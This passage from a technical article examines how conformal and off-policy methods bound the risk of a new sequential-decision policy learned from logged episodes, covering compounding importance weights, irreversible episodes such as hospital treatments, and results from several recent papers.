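The drawback is that the ratios multiply. If the new policy makes each action at most 1.1 times as probable as before, an episode of 100 steps can have a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. By the earlier relation, a tolerance of 0.05 requires 19 clean episodes for each unit of the largest weight, so this case needs about 262,000. The next table gives the number of clean episodes needed in other cases, with B = 1.

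| Largest ratio per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 24 | 29 | 52 | 138 |
| 1.1 | 50 | 128 | 2,231 | 262,000 |
| 1.5 | 1,096 | 63,000 | 12 billion | 8 × 10¹⁸ |

Conversely, 1,000 clean episodes allow a largest weight of about 53. That is a ratio of only 1.04 per step if it is spread evenly over 100 steps.

These figures describe the worst case, and typical episodes are much less extreme. Suppose the safe policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and the new policy chooses one of them 55 per cent of the time, so the ratios are 1.1 and 0.9. An episode reaches the weight of 13,800 only if the new policy picks its favoured action all 100 times, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. In a log of 1,000 episodes, the largest weight would typically be about 15, and the effective sample size would be about 370.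 The log therefore gives a usable estimate of the new policy's average loss. The 262,000 episodes are needed because the theorem bases its allowance for the unseen case on the largest possible weight.

The practical algorithm looks for the largest weight in a sample that includes proposals from the new policy. When each proposal is a whole episode, the operator must run the new policy in the real environment or in a simulator to generate proposals. An operator who can do neither has only the safe policy's episodes, in which high weights are rarest.

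Stability also becomes harder to achieve. If β rises by a factor of c, the step-by-step cap can change the probability of each action by a factor of up to c, and the probability of a whole episode of H steps by a factor of up to c^H. The constant K in the more general version of the theorem then equals H. In the three-action example with a tolerance of 0.05, exchanging one record changed the limit by 0.9 per cent on average. Over 100 steps, a change of that size compounds to 1.009¹⁰⁰ − 1, or 1.45, and the theorem guarantees nothing once this figure reaches 1. Even an average change of 0.1 per cent would give a bound of at least 0.15, three times the tolerance.

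### Episodes that cannot be taken back

Capping the weight of the whole episode would avoid most of these difficulties. In the example with ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, a cap of 50 would affect fewer than one in a thousand of the new policy's episodes, and about 1,000 clean records would be enough to support it. Conformal policy control would enforce such a cap by drawing a complete episode, computing its probability under both policies and sometimes discarding it. A hospital cannot do this, because it learns the full course of treatment only after the patient has received it.

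The hospital cannot reproduce the capped distribution in any other way either. Suppose half of all patients are weak on the second day under both policies, and the policies differ only in how they treat these patients. The safe policy gives the strong drug to 10 per cent of them, and the new policy gives it to 50 per cent. With β = 2, the cap reduces the total probability of weak patients' episodes to 0.7 of its value under the new policy and leaves the other episodes unchanged. After rescaling, weak patients make up 0.35/0.85, or 41 per cent, of the distribution. But half of the real patients are weak, and the choice of drug on the second day cannot change that. The hospital could carry out a policy that rescaled the weak patients' treatment probabilities separately, but that would be the step-by-step cap, whose weights multiply across steps.

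Rejection sampling still works when nothing outside the computer reacts until the sequence is complete. If a language model writes a 500-token answer, for example, the operator can discard it before anyone reads it. The operator can also discard a plan that fixes every step in advance before carrying it out, although such a plan cannot respond to events. An agent that sends emails or changes a live database halfway through its task has the same problem as the hospital. Its operator could run complete episodes in an isolated copy of the environment and discard some of them, but would then depend on the copy reacting as the real environment does.

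The operator can also choose at the start of each episode which policy will run it. If the new policy runs a share p of episodes, an episode's weight is 1 − p plus p times its weight under the new policy, so the largest weight is much smaller. Even so, if weights under the new policy can reach 13,800 and there are 1,000 clean records, calibration at a tolerance of 0.05 would limit p to about 0.4 per cent. The earlier worst-case argument for mixing two policies can allow a larger p, such as 3 per cent if the safe policy's true risk is known to be 0.02.

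### The limits of a fixed dataset

In the sequence-design experiment, the agent collected new records in every round, so the limit could start out cautious and loosen later. With a fixed dataset, the operator cannot test a small policy change and recalibrate on the results. The same episodes must also serve for training, calibration and any later check.

Many automatic controllers always choose the same action in a given state, so their logs contain no data on the alternatives. A little randomness helps less with sequences of decisions than with single ones. Suppose a controller departs from its rule in 1 per cent of steps. A log of 1,000 episodes with 100 steps each contains about 1,000 departures, which may be enough to assess each departure on its own. But if the new policy's advantage depends on three particular departures in a row, the chance that the log contains that sequence even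 once is at most about one in ten.

Datasets often pool the decisions of several people or programs. Suppose two operators each handled half of the episodes, and one always turned left while the other always turned right. An analyst who didn't know this would see that half of all turns were left and calculate the probability of an episode of ten left turns as 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The true probability is 0.5. For a new policy that always turns left, each all-left episode should have a weight of 2, but the analyst would give it 1,024.

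Even for a single operator, errors in estimated logging probabilities compound over the steps of an episode. If the estimates are 5 per cent too low at each of 100 steps, the episode's weight is 169 times too high. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (Ek and colleagues, 2023) allows for errors in the model of the past policy, including unmeasured confounding, but the user has to specify how large those errors could be.

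The timing of the losses also matters. Later actions cannot affect an earlier loss, so a loss at the tenth step can be weighted by the product of only the first ten ratios, which is at most 2.6 if each ratio is at most 1.1. When the log records only a final result, such as whether the patient survived, the product must include every ratio. The method does not account for harm that appears after the records stop.

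### Predicting how a fixed policy will do

Some earlier offline methods, such as conservative Q-learning and SPIBB, avoid episode weights. Conservative Q-learning does not explicitly bound the policy's risk, and SPIBB bounds only how far the new policy's return can fall below the safe policy's, at a chosen confidence level. Other researchers have kept the weights and applied conformal prediction to whole episodes.

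Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, build an interval for the total reward of a new episode. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of sequential decisions, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.) They extend the method of Taufiq and colleagues from single decisions to episodes. They weight each combination of starting state and total reward by the average weight of all episodes that share it. This average can be far less extreme than the weight of a single episode, but they have to estimate it from training data.

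The method was tested on a simulated shop that stores up to ten items and decides each day how many more to buy. The logging policy ordered a random number 40 per cent of the time and otherwise followed the best policy. The new policies ordered at random 15 to 65 per cent of the time. At 65 per cent, each poor order is 1.625 times as probable as in the log. Foffano and colleagues' formula then gives a largest episode weight of about 16,500 for 20 days and 270 million for 40 days.

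The intervals were meant to contain 90 per cent of outcomes. Over 20 days, the conformal intervals met this target for all the new policies. Intervals from a standard method, which combined importance weights with resampling, fell short as the new policy differed more from the old one. Over 40 days, the standard method met the target only when the two policies were almost the same, and the conformal intervals again did better.

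Estimating the weights was the main difficulty. Simulating episodes in a learned model of the shop did not work, although Taufiq and colleagues had made that approach work for single decisions. Training a neural network to predict the weights also worked poorly when the policies differed greatly, because most weights were then close to zero and a few were enormous. Foffano and colleagues used a direct average in their tests, which is possible only when the starting states and totals take a limited number of values. The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the range of the weights. Foffano and colleagues suggest that weighting by how often each policy visits a state, instead of by whole episodes, might reduce the effect of the horizon.

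This guarantee does concern the policy the operator will deploy. If the outcome were total cost instead of total reward, and a valid 90 per cent upper limit fell below the budget, at most one episode in ten would exceed the budget on average. But, as with single decisions, the guarantee holds only if the operator fixed the policy before looking at the calibration data.

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuipers, Tumu and colleagues, 2024) covers several agents that react to one another. When one agent changes its policy, the others' movements change too, even if they keep their old policies. The method predicts a region that should contain every agent's path. The predicted sequence includes the controlled agents' actions, so the method can calculate each weight exactly from the known policies, without estimating how the other agents behave.

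They still need the largest weight within the predicted region, and search for it by simulating episodes in a learned model. If the search misses the true maximum, the region is too small. The conformal policy control algorithm has the same weakness when it takes its largest weight from a sample.

In one test, three simulated agents moved around a plane, and one of them began to move downwards more often. Kuipers and colleagues wanted regions that would contain 95 per cent of the agents' paths. Ordinary conformal regions, which ignore the change of policy, fell short by up to 20 percentage points. The weighted regions reached 95 per cent when the added probability of moving downwards was at most about 0.2. Above that, they fell slightly short because the search underestimated the largest weight.

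Longer predictions also more often produced infinite regions, which contain every possible path and so are uninformative. With an added probability of 0.15, this happened in none of the eight-step predictions and 5 per cent of the twelve-step ones. In a simulated race between three cars, the weighted regions contained between 94.8 and 95.5 per cent of paths, but those predictions covered only four time steps, and the search used the true simulator instead of a learned model. Kuipers and colleagues warn that after a large enough change of policy, the ratio "can quickly explode" and the guarantee becomes trivial. Like the intervals for the shop, their regions describe what a fixed policy will do and are not a method for choosing a policy that meets a tolerance.

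### A lower bound on the return

*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) presents a procedure for deciding when to replace an existing controller. The procedure trains a new policy on part of the data and uses the rest to estimate a lower bound on the policy's average return. If the bound is higher than the old controller's average return, the operator deploys the new policy. Otherwise, training continues with more data. The procedure assumes the logging policy is unknown and estimates it by training a model to imitate the recorded actions.

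The procedure estimates the policy's return from each of 2,000 bootstrap samples of the test episodes and takes the 5th percentile of these estimates as the lower bound. The bound has approximately 95 per cent confidence when there is enough data, but that level is not guaranteed for a finite number of episodes.

Abdelwahed and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the return. Importance weighting multiplies the action ratios along each episode. A model-based estimate simulates the new policy in a learned model of the environment. The doubly robust estimate combines the two. In one simulation, a car had to build up enough speed to climb a hill. With a policy trained by a standard method, the average error was 49 for importance weighting, 7.9 for the model-based estimate and 6.2 for the doubly robust estimate. By the fourth round of data, the last two showed that the new policy was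 better than the old one. Importance weighting never showed the improvement, in this simulation or in a second one with a swinging pendulum.

These tasks were easier than usual because the researchers held each action for four time steps, which reduced the pendulum's horizon from 200 decisions to 50. The movements of a car or a pendulum are also simple to predict, which helped the learned models. Using a model avoids multiplying ratios, but an error in the model can bias the estimate no matter how much data the operator has.

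Real medical records were harder to model. Abdelwahed and colleagues used records of 19,418 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection. Doctors chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs at each of up to 19 steps. The only reward, given at the end, was −1 if the patient died within 48 hours of the last observation and +1 otherwise. The learned model predicted the course of the illness too poorly to show any improvement during training. The lower bound rose above the doctors' average return with the doubly robust estimate, but never with importance weighting. The decision to deploy would therefore have depended on the choice of estimator, and there was no way to tell from the records which one was right.

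The fixed dataset also weakened the statistical guarantee. Each round of the simulations used new test episodes, but for the sepsis records the researchers evaluated the policy 20 times on the same test patients. They acknowledge that this invalidates the stated confidence. If each evaluation had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a policy and the evaluations were independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 64 per cent. The real figure is probably lower, because successive evaluations used the same patients and similar policies.

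The bound does apply to the deployed policy, but it is approximate and covers only the average return. A policy could have a higher return than the old controller and still violate a safety constraint more often, unless the reward measures harm, as it partly does for sepsis.

### Guarantees that cover the data

*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal calibration during training. It starts from implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of a state using only the actions in the dataset. One setting, normally the same for every state, determines how optimistic these estimates are. UNIQ trains several value models and makes the estimates more cautious in states where the models disagree.

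The size of the models' disagreement means little by itself because it depends on the units of the reward. UNIQ therefore divides it by a high conformal quantile of residuals, which it computes on a held-out fifth of the dataset's transitions (single steps from one state to the next). Each residual is the gap between the estimated value of the first state and the sum of the reward and the discounted value of the next state.

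Upadhyay reports that UNIQ scored an average of 85.2 on nine simulated robot tasks, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning and 92.9 for a method that needs about ten times as much memory. It is hard to tell how much of the gain over implicit Q-learning is real. The results table labels UNIQ's scores "on best", which suggests the best point in training, while the other methods' scores come from earlier reports. On one task with a hopping robot, UNIQ scored 101.6 in that table but 59.3 in a separate single-run comparison. Removing the conformal scaling in that comparison reduced the score to 16.1, so the scaling seems to help. The user still has to choose another penalty for each task. On the hopping task, raising it from 0 to 1 reduced the score from 58.1 to 13.7.

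The conformal guarantee in UNIQ is only that the residual of another transition from the same dataset will probably be below the threshold. Upadhyay describes the threshold as a scale factor and notes that a deployed policy may visit states unlike those in the calibration data. The guarantee therefore does not limit the policy's risk, and the method has no separate measure of harm to which a tolerance could apply.

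*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) does measure harm, but its guarantee covers the episodes used for training. The method is for cases where nobody can write down a cost for every step, so people compare pairs of short clips and say which looks safer. A model trained on these comparisons gives each recorded episode a safety score. The method keeps the highest-scoring episodes and trains a policy to imitate them.

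To decide how many episodes to keep, the method uses labels showing whether each of 200 randomly chosen episodes exceeded its cost budget. It then applies Learn Then Test, starting with the top 15 per cent of scores and moving to larger selections as long as each one passes the test. This guarantees at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the episodes are unsafe. About 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the top 15 per cent. In a large dataset, the method can certify that selection if no more than four of the 30 are over budget.

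This limit applies to the chance, before calibration, that a wrong certificate will be issued, not to the share of issued certificates that are wrong. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, even the best selection contained too many unsafe episodes. Fewer than one in a hundred calibration samples led to a certificate, and all of those certificates were wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend estimating how often certification would succeed and reporting that rate with the certificate.

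In tests on 15 simulated tasks, the method certified a selection in four and returned a cautious selection, marked as uncertified, in the other 11. The tests used comparisons generated from the benchmark's own costs instead of human judgements. Of the 15 resulting policies, 12 stayed within budget on average, compared with two when the policy imitated every episode.

In a test with a swimming robot, training on mostly safe episodes did not produce a safe policy. The selection of episodes was uncertified, but only 14.5 per cent of them were unsafe, well within the limit of 25 per cent. The policy trained on them had an average cost of 58.9, against a budget of 20. Even a policy trained only on episodes known to be within budget had an average cost of about 37. Haroon and Fleming attribute this second failure to imitation errors. In a sequence of actions, a small error can lead to a state that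 the selected episodes never visited, where the policy has no example to follow.

The learning method also affects how reliably safe data leads to safe behaviour. Haroon and Fleming trained a second learner, which aims for a chosen level of reward and cost, on some of the selections. With the limit on unsafe episodes at 25 per cent, all 36 of its runs stayed within budget. With the limit at 40 per cent, this learner exceeded the budget for at least one selection in every navigation task, while the imitating policy stayed within budget for 22 of 24 selections.

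Another result is consistent with the argument that controlling single steps does not control whole episodes. Haroon and Fleming also tried weighting individual transitions by safety instead of selecting complete episodes. Even with the true costs, two running robots reached costs of 235 and 169 against a budget of 20. The researchers attribute this to step-by-step weighting, which breaks up the coordinated actions often needed to avoid danger. However, this experiment changed how the policy learned and did not test a cap on likelihood ratios.

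Haroon and Fleming also ran the finished policies and calculated bounds from the new episodes. Pooled over all 15 tasks, the upper bound on the chance of exceeding the budget was 22 per cent for their method and 63 per cent for imitating every episode. Using a stricter bound on average cost, they confirmed that the policies for ten tasks were within budget in every repetition. These bounds apply to the deployed policies, but calculating them required running those policies in a simulator, which a fixed dataset does not provide.
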